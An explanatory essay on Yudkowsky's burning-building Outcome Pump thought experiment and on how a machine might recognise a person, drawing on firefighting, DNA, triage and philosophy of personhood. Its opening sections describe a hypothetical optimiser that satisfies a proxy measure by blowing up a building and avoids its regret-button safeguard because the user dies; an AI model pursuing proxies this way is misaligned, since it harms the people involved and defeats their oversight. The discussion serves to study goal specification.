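# The burning-building rescue example and the problem of defining a person for an AI

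## The burning-building example and what it was written to show

The burning-building example is a thought experiment about giving instructions to a powerful machine. Someone stands outside a burning building with their elderly mother still inside, and has a device that can bring about almost any outcome they can describe. They ask it to increase their mother's distance from the building, and it does so by blowing the building up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the example in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which he posted on 24 November 2007. Others have since retold it in print and on film.

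The general difficulty is goal specification, which means stating, in a form a machine can act on, which outcomes count as success. People seldom have to do this for one another. A neighbour who hears "get my mother out of there" understands without being told that she should come out alive, by the stairs if possible, and that nobody should be killed on the way. Defining a person is a narrower difficulty within this one. A machine with the goal of saving people must be able to tell a person from smoke, furniture and falling plaster, and it is far from obvious what physical or biological test would do that. The story bears on both difficulties, but on one much more than the other.

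### The Outcome Pump

The user in the story is in a wheelchair and cannot go in, and nobody is within earshot. The user has an Outcome Pump, a pocket device with a tiny time machine inside that resets time unless a specified event occurs. If the user connects it to a coin and specifies heads, the coin comes up heads, because the device resets time whenever the coin lands tails. To the user this looks like extraordinary luck. The Pump cannot break the laws of physics, and if the requested event is too improbable, the device fails mechanically before the event occurs. The user can also rank outcomes by degree instead of specifying a yes-or-no event, by making a reset less likely for outcomes that score higher.

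Yudkowsky insists that the Pump is not sentient. It has no beliefs about its user and no grasp of language, so it cannot misunderstand anyone or bear a grudge. It is only an optimiser, meaning a system that searches among possible actions or outcomes for those that score highest on a given measure. The Pump does this by discarding futures until a high-scoring one remains. Any failure must therefore come from the measure the user entered, or from how strongly the reset probabilities enforce it.

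The Pump does not accept English, so the user has to specify the wish using 3D scanners that cover the immediate surroundings and some pattern-matching software. The user holds up a photograph of the mother's head and shoulders and has the software find the match in the scan. The match covers only what the photograph shows, so the user extends it to her whole body with object contiguity, a rule that selects whatever is physically continuous with the matched part. The user then sets the score as the distance between her body and the centre of the building, with a greater distance making a reset less likely. Finally, the user shouts the wish aloud for luck and presses Enter.

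After a short pause, the gas main under the building explodes. The blast throws the mother's broken body into the air and rapidly away from the building's former centre, so the outcome scores very well on the measure entered.

Distance was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the user wanted, which was her safety. In most fires it would be a decent one, because people who get far from a burning building have generally walked or been carried by a firefighter, and they tend to survive. But a score that keeps rising with distance favors unusual ways of moving her even farther, and those can leave her far from the building but not safe.

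The Pump also has a safeguard, which fails for the same reason. The device has an Emergency Regret Button on its side, and every wish automatically carries an enormous penalty for futures in which the user presses it. The designers presumably meant this to steer the device away from anything that would upset its owner. In the story, the user has just begun to reach for the button when a burning beam falls from the sky and kills them instantly. An unpressed button stood in for a contented user, but the button also stays unpressed when the user is dead, so that future avoids the penalty too.

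### Why the patches do not run out

The natural response is to forbid the explosion. Yudkowsky explains how to do this with the available equipment by making a reset almost certain in any future where the building's materials end up spread over too large a volume. The mother then gets out without an explosion, but by falling from a second-storey window, and she dies of a broken neck.

The next attempt is a parody of the Open-Source Wish Project, which tried to draft wishes without loopholes. The post opens with a passage from version 1.1 of the project's wish for immortality, which sets the wisher's rate of healing at three standard deviations above average and caps disabling illness at ten days in a row or fifteen in a year. Yudkowsky drafts a similar wish for the mother. He defines her as the woman who gave birth to the wisher and shares half the wisher's genes. He asks for her to be outside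 the boundaries of the nearest burning building, then starts listing outcomes to exclude: the building exploding, its walls crumbling so that it no longer has boundaries, and a wait until the fire is out and a rescue worker can carry away her body. The draft trails off without ruling out the fall from the window.

Each of these exceptions forbids an event, but the user objects to its consequence. The user foresees an explosion killing the mother and bans explosions, but the ban doesn't cover other events that would also kill her. A list of banned events records the user's judgments without recording what those judgments are based on. Yudkowsky compares this procedure to building a calculator by entering sums one at a time, such as 15 + 15 = 30 and 15 + 16 = 31. Every entry is correct, but however many the programmer adds, the machine still has no rule for addition.

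The user also cannot easily foresee which events need banning. A human rescuer would not think of blowing up the building, so the user does not think to prohibit it; people pass over terrible plans without noticing. Yudkowsky draws a parallel from biology. Some early theorists of group selection held that selection for small populations would produce animals that restrained their own breeding. When experimenters imposed such selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, mainly of immature females. The theorists had considered only solutions they would have used themselves. A more powerful device makes the problem worse because it has more ways to reach the goal. A nuclear weapon would move the mother farther from the building than a gas main explosion would, and throwing her out of the Solar System would move her farther still.

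All this suggests wishing directly for the consequence, that she be alive, rather than for an event. That wish is far better and deals with both the explosion and the broken neck, but it still leaves out a good deal. She might survive with dreadful burns. She might be unhurt but traumatised, as in the post's example of a giant purple monster that bursts in and seizes her, which is worse than being escorted out by a fireman but better than death. A wormhole might drop her on a desert island, in good health but unable to see her family again. The rescue might also harm others. Losing the family dog seems acceptable and losing a stranger does not, and Yudkowsky also asks about a convicted murderer, two murderers, every surviving copy and memory of a Bach fugue, and a mother with an illness that will kill her within eighteen months anyway. An optimiser has to rank all such outcomes, and anything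 its measure omits has no effect on the ranking.

Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The examples do not quite support this, because some of the values they involve matter much more than others. A wish that covered the mother's life and health and the lives of bystanders, but not Bach, would still be a good wish to have in a fire. A reader made a related point in a comment on the post, that the mistakes that would horrify people are mostly about questions they could have answered at once. A mistake about a preference that is truly hard to work out, such as the choice between 200 years of life with a 20% risk of a painful death and 201 years with a 21% risk, does the wisher little harm. Yudkowsky's best support for the stronger claim is that nobody can tell beforehand which value a given way of granting the wish will put at stake. This matters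 less for a device limited to what ordinarily happens at fires than for one that can use nuclear weapons.

### Complexity of value

The thesis behind the story, called "complexity of value," is that no short description captures everything people care about in an outcome. "Complexity" here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A one-line program can print a million digits that alternate between one and zero, so their complexity is tiny. The shortest program that prints a record of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the record. Yudkowsky grants that some finite description must cover all the judgments a person would make, because a brain is finite, but he claims that even the shortest such description is long.

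Yudkowsky later set the thesis out in parts in *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia-style article last edited in 2016. The article starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. The first part of the thesis is that these values really are many and do not follow from one another. The second is that no clever principle compresses them, though Jeremy Bentham hoped to reduce them to pleasure. The third is that value is fragile. If an exact specification of a worthwhile happy life took 1,000 bytes, a machine working from 950 of them might achieve none of the value instead of the expected 95%. His example is a specification that omits only the requirement that a conscious being live the life.

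Yudkowsky supports the second part with a counting argument. There are far fewer short descriptions than long strings, so most long strings cannot have a short description. He puts the share of 1,000-byte strings that compress to 990 bytes at under 1 in 1,024. That bound is far too generous, because ten bytes is eighty bits and the true share is nearer one in 10<sup>24</sup>. The argument is sound for strings drawn at random, but human values are not a random draw, and plenty of intricate things have short recipes. The count therefore creates only a presumption that human values have no short description, and Yudkowsky concedes that there is no general proof. He also allows for an exception. A very small program might locate human values by re-running evolutionary histories until a species like ours turned up, but this would take an impossible amount of computing, and a hundred billion intelligent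 species would be created and discarded along the way. The thesis therefore covers only specifications that someone could acceptably use.

The thesis also has a limit that matters a great deal for recognising people. Yudkowsky frames it around an AI that must be complete when its makers finish it, with no further data from humans. The thesis concerns how much information the goal must contain, and leaves open where that information might come from. He compares coding "worthwhile happiness" by hand to writing a formal rule for which pictures contain cats, and calls both impossible. Nobody did write the rule for cats, but machines now recognise cats very well because engineers trained them on examples, so a long description doesn't have to be written by hand.

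In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010), Wei Dai accepted that values are complex but objected to an inference he saw others on the discussion site LessWrong making, that outcomes must therefore be complex too. An agent that faithfully inherited all of human value might still bring about a simple future. The burning-building example shows this on a small scale. The user hopes for a simple outcome, in which an old woman walks out of the front door on somebody's arm. The complexity is all in the standard that would rank this above every other way for her to end up outside.

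### How the retellings changed it

The 2007 story contains no AI, and in a May 2024 note Yudkowsky objected to readers who take it as a prediction about what AI systems would fail to understand. The best-known retelling, in Luke Muehlhauser's *Value is Complex and Fragile* (2012), does link the story to AI explicitly. Muehlhauser advised readers who pictured advanced AI as a kind of super-butler to imagine an Outcome Pump instead. He introduced the comparison with an example of a friend who asked a human assistant in India to find him a bicycle he could buy that day. She sent bikes from all over the world, then expensive local ones, then children's bikes, then adult bikes in need of repair. Even between two people, it seems, a request can go wrong four times in a row, although each of these errors took only an email to correct.

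Muehlhauser changed the burning-building example in three ways. He dropped the photograph and the contiguity rule, so the user just speaks the wish and presses Enter. He made the Regret Button work, so it rolls back time and the user can try again. He also let the user state a quite good wish after the explosion, the broken neck and a dozen more attempts. The wish is that within ten minutes the mother, again defined by birth and shared genes, will be sitting comfortably in the next chair with no physical or mental damage. Thirteen firemen immediately rush into the house. One finds her and carries her to the chair, and the other twelve die or suffer crippling injuries.

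Removing the photograph changes the story more than it appears to. A device that takes spoken English seems like it should know what its owner means, so the explosion reads as a failure of comprehension. In the original, the device received only a selected body and a number, so there was nothing to comprehend. The third wish, however, is an improvement, because it shows that a wish can be a disaster even when the mother comes through in perfect condition, which the 2007 version only raises in its questions about dogs and murderers.

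Rational Animations released an animated film of the story, *The hidden complexity of wishes*, on 27 September 2023, by which time most of the example's audience understood it as a story about AI. The film keeps the Outcome Pump and uses the story to illustrate why it is so hard to specify human values to a powerful optimiser. It adds that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems follow complex goals that track those values.

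### Three tasks in one wish

Together, the versions show that a wish for a rescue must separately identify the right person, specify the condition she must be in, and rule out other harm.

| Wish | Picks out the mother by | Condition required of her | Other harm ruled out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the building (2007) | Photograph and contiguity | None | Only what would make the user press the button | Explosion; mother and user die |
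| The same, with no explosion (2007) | Photograph and contiguity | None | Scattering of the building | She falls and breaks her neck |
| Comfortable in the next chair (2012) | Birth and shared genes | No physical or mental damage | None | She is safe; twelve firemen die or suffer crippling injuries |

The first of these tasks never fails. The explosion throws the mother's own body through the air and breaks her neck, and in the 2012 version the fireman brings the right woman to the chair. If the matching had gone wrong, a stranger or a framed portrait of the mother might have been moved instead. Yudkowsky assumes that the scanner works and that contiguity picks out the mother's body, though a program that applied contiguity literally might also include her clothes, her armchair and the floor. These assumptions are reasonable in a story about values, but they mean that the explosion is not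 evidence for or against a machine's ability to find a person in a fire.

The photograph serves as a recognition test, a rule for identifying people in sensor data. The distance score serves as a goal criterion, a condition that an outcome must meet to count as success, however it came about. Improving the recognition test does not supply the goal criterion, because a machine could reliably recognize a mother and still lack a correct criterion for saving her.

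But a good recognition test makes a bad goal criterion. In a fire, the rescuer needs a test that still identifies the woman when she is unconscious, face down, black with soot, or dead. A goal criterion has to distinguish between those same conditions, or a corpse on the lawn would satisfy it as well as a survivor. Neither a better photograph nor a scanner that made no mistakes would therefore have kept her from being thrown into the air. The two also apply at different times. The scanner matches the photograph against the present scene, where the woman is still in one piece, and nothing in the wish requires the matter it selects to stay that way. The goal criterion has to cover possible futures, including many that no one has seen or thought of.

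The photograph also makes the wish easier to specify because it shows a particular woman whom the user already knows. If the wish were to get everybody out, no photograph would show everybody, and the user would need a rule that includes strangers, infants and a man under a collapsed ceiling with one hand showing, but excludes shop-window dummies and perhaps the dog. Yudkowsky touches on this problem only in passing, when he asks whether a frozen head is a person and how much a chimpanzee is worth. A machine whose goal is to save people would need such a rule, because it would have no story to identify whom it should save.

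## Physical and biological tests for finding a human being in a fire

People have long tried to write a rule that picks out human beings. Diogenes Laertius, an ancient biographer of the Greek philosophers, says Plato won applause for defining man as a featherless biped. Diogenes the Cynic then plucked a fowl, carried it into Plato's school and announced that this was Plato's man. The Platonists responded by adding "with broad nails". *A Joke in Diogenes Laertius* (2007) notes that the definition goes back to Plato's *Statesman*, where it distinguishes the human herd that a statesman tends from other herds.

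Diogenes' plucked chicken shows that the definition of a human as a featherless biped is too broad. The definition also excludes some people, such as a man who has lost a leg, though Diogenes did not raise that problem. Adding broad nails to the definition rules out the chicken, but the man is still excluded.

Any recognition test can fail in both of these ways, and the ordinary contents of a house are enough to make each likely test do so.

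| Test | Wrongly admits | Wrongly leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Body shape | A dressmaker's mannequin | A child curled up at the back of a wardrobe |
| Face match | A framed photograph | The right woman, face down or black with soot |
| Connected matter | The armchair she has slumped in | Her legs, if a fallen beam hides her waist |
| Heat and movement | The dog | An unconscious man in a room hotter than he is |
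| Human DNA | Hair in a brush; a corpse | Anyone the machine cannot take a sample from |
| Breathing | The dog; a training manikin | Someone who stopped breathing a minute ago |
| Pulse | The dog; the same manikin | A patient whose heart pump leaves no pulse to feel |

### Shape, face and connected matter

Shape and face are surface features, so they are easy to copy and hide. Amon, Hamins and Rowe (2006), in *First Responder Thermal Imaging Cameras*, tested firefighters' cameras on a heated mannequin in firefighter gear. A machine that looked for warm human shapes in human clothes would have mistaken the mannequin for a person. Missing a real person is more worrying, because people in a fire get under beds and behind doors, and pull blankets over themselves.

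The contiguity rule from the Outcome Pump story has a different weakness. It only works once part of a person has been found, and then it includes everything connected to that part without distinguishing between the pieces. If the mother is clutching a grandchild, the rule counts the two of them as one object. Yudkowsky also asks whether it is worth extracting the rest of her if a burning beam has crushed her foot, and then what to do if the beam has crushed her head. Anyone would still rescue her with a crushed foot, but the rule gives no reason to answer the second question differently, because it treats a foot and a head as equivalent connected pieces.

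### Heat and movement

Heat looks more promising, because fire crews do search for it. A thermal imaging camera turns infrared radiation into a picture, and in a cool building a living person appears bright against a dark background. In *TIC Usage & Victim Identification*, Andrew Starnes (2023), a retired battalion chief who trains firefighters, warns that this picture misleads crews who have practised only in artificial smoke, because they expect a victim to be "white hot". Living skin is at about 92 to 98°F (33 to 37°C), so a victim appears dark or grey once the background passes 200°F (93°C).

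As the room heats up, a person therefore changes from the bright shape in the thermal image to the dark one, and at some point is about as warm as the wall behind them. When heat fills the view, the camera also switches to a less sensitive mode and loses detail in the cooler parts of the image, where the victim now is. NIST's *Thermal Imaging*, a page from the US standards institute, reports that intense heat can saturate the detector, while in a scene near room temperature the differences may be too faint to distinguish from noise.

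Brightness in a thermal image also doesn't distinguish the living from the dead. A body that has been dead in a fire for some time absorbs heat without producing any, so it either blends into the background or gradually warms up. According to Starnes, a heated rescue manikin appears white at first, which is how untrained firefighters expect a victim to look.

Infrared also stops at the first surface it meets. Fire Apparatus Magazine's *Where Can't I Use a Thermal Imaging Camera* includes a picture of a trapped person huddling behind a curtain, and the camera shows only the curtain. Window glass is nearly opaque to infrared, according to Firehouse's *thermal imaging consistent use is key*, so a crew outside cannot use the camera to see through a closed window. Water spray absorbs infrared too. In *Thermal Imaging*, Kihn describes a crew whose camera was helping until thirteen sprinkler heads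 went off. The crew lost the picture and went back to searching by hand.

Requiring movement might exclude the manikin, but it would also exclude unconscious people, who most need rescuing. Movement can also produce a false positive. Glass doors, tiled bathrooms and commercial kitchens reflect infrared, so a firefighter can see their own reflection as a warm, upright, moving human figure. Starnes advises waving at the figure to check whether it is a reflection.

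### DNA and the definition of a mother

Of the candidates, DNA sounds the most like a scientific definition. Read the Sequences' *Similarity Clusters*, one of Yudkowsky's essays on how words work, grants that the right set of gene sequences could single out all humans and only humans, "at least for now". But a DNA test is useless for finding people in a fire. It detects human material, which is also found on a hairbrush, and it requires a sample and laboratory work that would take longer than the fire lasts.

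Genes are more useful for identifying a particular person, as in the parody wish, which defines the mother by shared genes and birth. The first clause, about sharing half the wisher's genes, has to be read charitably. Any two humans have nearly identical gene sequences, so "half" has to mean the half that a child inherits from one parent.

If the wisher is adopted, both clauses describe the birth mother, who may be at home in another city, rather than the woman in the burning building. The birth mother is already outside the building, as the wish requires, so an Outcome Pump could satisfy the wish by doing nothing while the adoptive mother burns to death.

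With egg donation, one woman supplies the genes and another gives birth, so nobody fits both criteria and the wish refers to no one.

The mother's identical twin has the same genes, so the first clause fits both sisters and only the second rules the twin out. That clause concerns something that happened decades ago, and a scanner shows only the building as it is now. About one birth in 250 produces identical twins, and according to *Preparing for Shotgun Sequencing in Forensic Genetics*, the standard forensic DNA test usually cannot tell them apart. Sequencing the whole genome may distinguish them, because each twin picks up a few mutations after the embryo splits. In one pair, researchers found five single-letter differences that they could use.

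More ordinary relatives can defeat the test too. In *A case of false mother included with 46 autosomal STR markers*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2015) describe a couple in China who went to register a boy they said they had found abandoned soon after his birth, two years earlier. Officials asked for a DNA test to confirm that he was not theirs. The husband's profile ruled him out, but the wife's matched the boy's at all 46 standard markers. The maternity index was 3.3 × 10<sup>13</sup>, meaning the results were 33 trillion times more probable if she was his mother than if she was unrelated to him. She still denied having given birth to him, and further tests proved her right. Thirteen of 20 markers on the X chromosome did not fit, and mitochondrial DNA, which children get from their mothers, also ruled her out. She was the sister of the boy's biological father, a possibility the index had not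 considered because it compared only a mother with an unrelated woman.

A DNA test can also mistake one person for two. *A case of chimerism-induced paternity confusion* (Sheets, Baird and colleagues, 2017) describes an American couple whose second son had a blood type that theirs could not explain. Two paternity tests excluded the father. A broader test of over 700,000 markers then suggested that he was the boy's uncle. He turned out to be a chimera, a person with two genomes, probably because he had absorbed a twin early in the womb. About a tenth of his semen carried the second genome, and his son had inherited from it. A mother could be a chimera too, and blood transfusions and transplants can leave smaller traces of a donor's cells in the recipient.

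*The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (Read the Sequences) uses "mother" as an example of a category without a sharp boundary. At the centre is a woman who conceives, gives birth to and raises a child. Egg donors, surrogates and adoptive mothers each lack some of these features and lie at various distances from the centre. On this view, there may be no list of properties that all and only mothers have.

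In most of these cases, though, the person making the wish knows whom they want rescued. An adopted daughter wants her adoptive mother, and the photograph in the original story would have identified the right woman, even though it looks crude beside a genetic definition. It would have been unreliable only in the case of the twin.

### Breathing and pulse

Breathing and pulse are signs of life, but they don't identify a human being, because a dog has both and a manikin can simulate them. *Accuracy of breathing and radial pulse assessment by non-medical persons* (Suzuki, Sakaniwa and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of 424 Japanese schoolteachers on such a manikin. It could breathe at four rates, one of them zero, and its wrist pulse could be weak, normal, strong or absent. The teachers had ten seconds for each check and sat comfortably beside a clean plastic arm, which is easier than checking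 a person in a fire. They judged correctly 96.2% of the time whether the manikin was breathing, but the pulse was harder. Of the 379 teachers whose manikin had a pulse, 32 missed it, so 32 of the 74 who reported no pulse were wrong.

Health professionals also have trouble checking for a pulse. *Hands-free continuous carotid Doppler ultrasound for detection of the pulse* cites a study in which only 38% of health staff could tell within ten seconds whether there was a pulse in the neck. In another study, on heart-surgery patients with a systolic blood pressure above 80, 45% of the participants missed the pulse.

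Even a skilled rescuer may find no pulse in a living patient who has a left ventricular assist device, an implanted pump that takes over much of the work of a failing heart. Modern devices pump blood in a continuous stream, and Zaloznik Djordjevic, Özkan and colleagues (2023), in *Common Complications and Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation in Patients with Left Ventricular Assist Devices*, tell emergency staff not to expect a pulse. They recommend checking the colour of the skin and how fast it returns after pressure, measuring blood flow with ultrasound, and listening over the left side of the chest for the hum of the pump. How to interpret such tests depends on the circumstances, since in nearly everybody else a humming chest would be a reason to suspect that the body was a machine.

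Breathing is also an unreliable test in some cases. A person who stopped breathing a minute ago may start again if someone clears the airway, and a person whose heart has stopped may keep gasping for a while. For patients on ventilators, doctors and courts have had to define death by the state of the brain instead.

### What rescuers do

Firefighters find people partly by not trusting any single test. Starnes recommends that crews scan a room from low to high with the camera as they enter, then put it away while they move. Harvey, in *Thermal Imaging*, says that looking at a bed through the camera is not enough to rule out a victim and that "only a hand search can do that". He is a product manager for a company that makes the cameras, so he has no commercial reason to understate what they can do.

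Once rescuers have found people, they use written rules with exact thresholds to decide whom to treat first. One well-known set is START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), which a hospital and a fire department in Newport Beach, California, developed in the 1980s for accidents with more casualties than responders can treat at once. Responders first call out to everyone who can walk and send them to one side as minor cases. They then check the breathing of each remaining casualty. If someone is not breathing, they open the airway. A person who still does not breathe gets a black tag, for dead or beyond help, and one who starts to breathe gets a red tag, for immediate treatment. Casualties also get a red tag if they take more than 30 breaths a minute, have no pulse at the wrist or, in some versions, have skin that takes more than two seconds to regain its colour after pressure. Finally, responders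 ask the person to follow a simple command, such as squeezing a hand. Anyone who cannot gets a red tag, and the others can wait a little.

None of these steps tests whether the casualty is a human being. START uses numbers for breathing and circulation because responders disagree about urgency and need to settle it quickly, but they don't need a number to recognize a human being. The table's pulse test for living people would exclude the patient with the heart pump, whereas START moves that patient to the front of the queue because the pulse is missing. The missing pulse is just as misleading in START, but the error does little harm there.

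### How far a rough test will go

An obvious reply to these counterexamples is that rescue does not need an exact definition. Yudkowsky makes a version of this reply in Read the Sequences, where he says that "featherless biped" is a good clue for telling humans from houses, vases and sandwiches, as long as there are no plucked chickens around. A clue only has to lead the listener to the right group of things. The listener can then see what else the members have in common and use that to tell a human from a plucked chicken.

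A machine should combine these tests by counting each one as evidence, weighted by how strongly it indicates a human being. Requiring a candidate to pass every test would exclude the mannequin and the hairbrush, but it would also leave the unconscious, soot-covered woman in the fire. Accepting any candidate that passes a single test would save her, but the machine would also mistake the hairbrush for a person.

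The weight of a cue is its likelihood ratio: how often the cue turns up when a person is there, divided by how often it turns up when nobody is. The following figures are invented. A crew at a bedroom door thinks there is a 5% chance that someone is inside, which is odds of 1 to 19. The camera shows a body-sized patch on the floor, which would appear in 50% of rooms with a person in them and 5% of rooms without, a ratio of 10. Somebody hears what could be a cough, with a ratio of 5. A neighbour says that the lodger sleeps in there, with a ratio of 8. Multiplying the odds by all three gives

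(1/19) × 10 × 5 × 8 = 400/19,

or about 21 to 1, which is a probability of about 95%. The best of the three cues alone would have raised it only to 34%. None of them comes anywhere near a definition of a person, and the neighbour has not even looked.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the cues are independent, meaning that among occupied rooms, and again among empty ones, one cue does not make the others more likely. A large dog lying on the floor would violate this condition because it could cause both the patch and the cough. If the crew knows about the dog, those two ratios might fall to about 1, leaving only the neighbour's word and a probability of about 30%. The figure of 33 trillion in the maternity case was wrong for a similar reason, because nobody had considered an aunt as the alternative, and a likelihood ratio is only as reliable as the alternative used to calculate it.

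But the crew does not have to be 95% sure, or even 30%. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that missing a person is 1,000 times as bad as making a wasted trip. Searching is worth it when the expected cost of staying out exceeds the expected cost of going in. If *p* is the probability that someone is inside, that means

1,000 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*),

which holds whenever *p* is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The room with the dog passes easily. So does the room before anyone has seen or heard anything, at 5%.

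With stakes like these, the crew has to establish that a room is empty. Lowering the probability that someone is inside from 5% to 0.1% takes evidence about fifty times as likely in an empty room as in an occupied one. If a glance through the camera misses a third of the people present, seeing nobody lowers the probability only to 1.7%, and the crew should still go in. A hand search that misses one person in a hundred lowers it to 0.05% if it finds nobody, and the crew can then move on. These numbers are also made up, but they show why Harvey's advice about beds is sound even for someone with an excellent camera.

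The argument's weak point is its assumption that entering the building carries little risk. Going into a burning building is dangerous, as it was for the twelve firemen in the 2012 retelling. If each trip carried a 1% chance of killing a rescuer, and the crew counted all lives equally, they would need to be about 1% sure that someone was inside. If the chance of death were 10%, they would need to be about 10% sure, and the bare 5% would no longer be enough. The patch, the cough and the neighbour would then matter a great deal, because accurate recognition is most useful when acting on a mistake could do serious harm.

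Even so, I don't think any case in the table would stop a sensible crew from doing its job. When a test mistakes an object such as a mannequin for a person, the crew usually just makes an unnecessary trip up the stairs before someone notices the error. Crews can find most of the people a single test would miss by considering several cues and not ruling anyone out for failing one.

 The condition about plucked chickens holds too, since nobody stocks a burning house with objects chosen to fool the rescuers.

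These tests are good enough to identify whom to look for in a house fire, but they do not define what counts as having rescued them. Somebody also had to choose the 1,000 in the calculation by deciding how much worse it is to miss a person than to make a wasted trip. Better cues from the camera or the neighbour would not supply that figure.

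## Where human, alive and person come apart

A fire crew does not have to decide whether it is there to rescue humans, living beings or persons, because nearly everyone it carries out is all three. But the categories are distinct, and a few beings belong to only one or two of them.

A member of the human species is an individual organism of the species *Homo sapiens*. Hair in a brush contains human DNA, but it is not a member because it is not an individual organism. A living organism is a body whose parts work together to keep the whole going by taking in energy, repairing damage and fighting off infection. A dog is a living organism, but a kidney on ice is not, even while its cells are alive. A person is a being whose life and interests count morally in their own right. Biologists can usually determine whether something fits the first two definitions. The third does not specify which beings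 fit it, and philosophers disagree about what those beings must have in common.

### What makes something a person

John Locke distinguished "man" from "person" in the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1694). By "man" he meant a human being, a living body organised in a certain way. It remains the same man as long as one life continues in that body, however often its matter changes. A person is a thinking being that can consider itself as itself at different times and places. Locke expected people to call a human-shaped creature a man even if it had no more reason than a cat, and to call a philosophising parrot a parrot. If a prince's consciousness, including his memories, moved into a cobbler's body, the result would be the same person as the prince but the same man as the cobbler.

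Locke mainly wanted to know who can justly be held responsible for a past act, so his test is not well suited to deciding whom to rescue from a fire. A two-month-old baby can't be held responsible for anything and probably does not consider itself as itself, but nobody would leave it in a burning building for that reason.

In *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion* (1973), Mary Anne Warren pointed out that "human" can mean a member of the species or a full member of the moral community, and that arguments against abortion often switch from one meaning to the other. To separate them, she imagined a space traveller who meets unknown creatures and has to work out whether they are people or possible food. She suggested looking for consciousness, especially the capacity to feel pain; reasoning; self-motivated activity; communication on an indefinite range of subjects; and a concept of oneself.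 A person need not have all five, and Warren thought the first two or three might be enough. Her only firm claim was that a being with none of them is not a person. It follows that someone who has permanently lost consciousness is a living human being but no longer a person.

Warren accepted in a later postscript that newborns are not persons by her criteria, but argued that killing them is still generally wrong, largely because other people want them to live. A rescue machine that used her criteria would therefore need a separate rule for newborns.

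In *The Human Animal* (1997), Eric Olson defends animalism, the view that each of us is a human animal and lasts as long as that animal's life-sustaining functions continue, whatever happens to its memory or personality. On this view, something can be a person for only part of its existence, much as someone can be a student for only part of their life. Olson was once a fetus that could not think and could become a patient who cannot think, but he would be the same animal throughout. If surgeons moved his cerebrum, the upper part of the brain that does the thinking, into another man's skull, that man would wake up with Olson's memories, but Olson would be the animal left behind without a cerebrum.

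Animalism is a view about what we are, and it does not settle which animals matter or why. Olson allows that what we care about in survival might depend on the cerebrum. An animalist could therefore agree with Warren about whom to rescue but disagree with her about who is in the bed.

### How much of the mother has to come out

Near the end of the 2007 post, Yudkowsky asks several questions about how much of the mother is worth saving, including one in which a beam has crushed her body and left only her head. In a real fire, a head without a working heart would lose consciousness within seconds and die within minutes. But if doctors could keep it alive, Locke and Warren would both say that saving it saves her, since it still thinks and remembers. Animalists disagree about whether such a head would be a badly injured animal or only an organ. Most people would probably agree with Locke and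 want the head rescued.

If the beam has crushed her head but spared her body, there is no person left to save by Locke's and Warren's definitions. A ventilator might still keep her heart beating for a time, and doctors have sustained pregnancies for weeks in brain-dead women. That outcome would satisfy a wish to the Outcome Pump for a warm human body with a heartbeat.

The frozen head is harder to classify. Yudkowsky imagines a cryonics team waiting outside, ready to freeze the mother's head in the hope that later technology will revive her. Hershenov (2020), in *Do Pro-Lifers Believe What They Claim to Believe?*, suggests in a footnote that frozen beings are not alive, because they are not metabolising, and not dead, because they could metabolise again in something like their normal surroundings. He was writing about embryos, which clinics thaw routinely. Nobody has revived a frozen human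 head, so a head fits his description only if somebody eventually learns how. If a revived head remembered the mother's life, Locke would have to call it the same person. Whether to save the head therefore depends partly on how likely medicine is to find a way to revive it, and partly on how much a very small chance of getting her back is worth.

A chimpanzee is alive but not human. It feels pain, solves problems and acts on its own initiative, and many chimpanzees recognise themselves in mirrors, so by Warren's list it has a better claim to be a person than a newborn does. But Yudkowsky asks how much a chimpanzee is worth, and the answer can be a matter of degree. Someone might well send a rescuer into a burning zoo for a chimpanzee, then call the rescuer back after hearing that a keeper was trapped next door.

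### Terri Schiavo and the definition of death

Yudkowsky also asks whether Terri Schiavo is a person. She had died two years before he wrote, after a highly publicized dispute over whether to keep her alive.

Schiavo was 26 when her heart stopped at home in Florida on 25 February 1990. Paramedics restarted it, but the lack of oxygen had already damaged her brain. Doctors diagnosed a persistent vegetative state, which meant she slept and woke, opened her eyes and breathed without help, but showed no reliable sign of awareness. A tube supplied her food and water. In 1998 her husband, Michael, asked a court for permission to remove it. Her parents opposed him and said she responded to them. In 2000 Judge George Greer found clear and convincing evidence that she would not have wanted to go on living this way.

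Doctors removed Schiavo's feeding tube in 2001, and another judge had it replaced two days later. They removed it again in 2003, and within a week the Florida legislature passed a law that let the governor order it back. The state's supreme court later struck down the law. Doctors removed the tube for the last time on 18 March 2005. Congress hurriedly gave the federal courts power to review the case, but they declined to intervene, and Schiavo died on 31 March. At the autopsy her brain weighed 615 grams, about half the expected weight. Her gravestone lists 25 February 1990 as the day she "departed this earth" and 31 March 2005 as the day she was "at peace".

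Only the second date counts in law. Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a 1980 model statute for US states, people are dead once they have irreversibly lost either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem" (reprinted in Queensborough Community College's *Legal Definitions of Death*). Forty of 56 US jurisdictions have adopted the Act, and the other 16 have similar rules, according to Pope's *Brain Death Statutes*. Schiavo met neither condition because her brainstem, which controls breathing, still worked. The brain condition matters mostly for patients on ventilators and accounts for about 2% of US deaths, according to *Role of Clinical and Multimodality Neuroimaging in the Evaluation of Brain Death*.

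The Act leaves the tests for death to "accepted medical standards", currently a guideline that four US medical societies issued in 2023. Cormier, Marinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Determination of Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria in Adults*, still use it to teach doctors to perform the examination. The doctor must establish that the patient is in a coma with a known and sufficient cause, that reflexes such as the pupils' response to light are absent, and that the patient makes no effort to breathe as carbon dioxide builds up in the blood. The Act thus works like a goal criterion, with the guideline as the recognition test.

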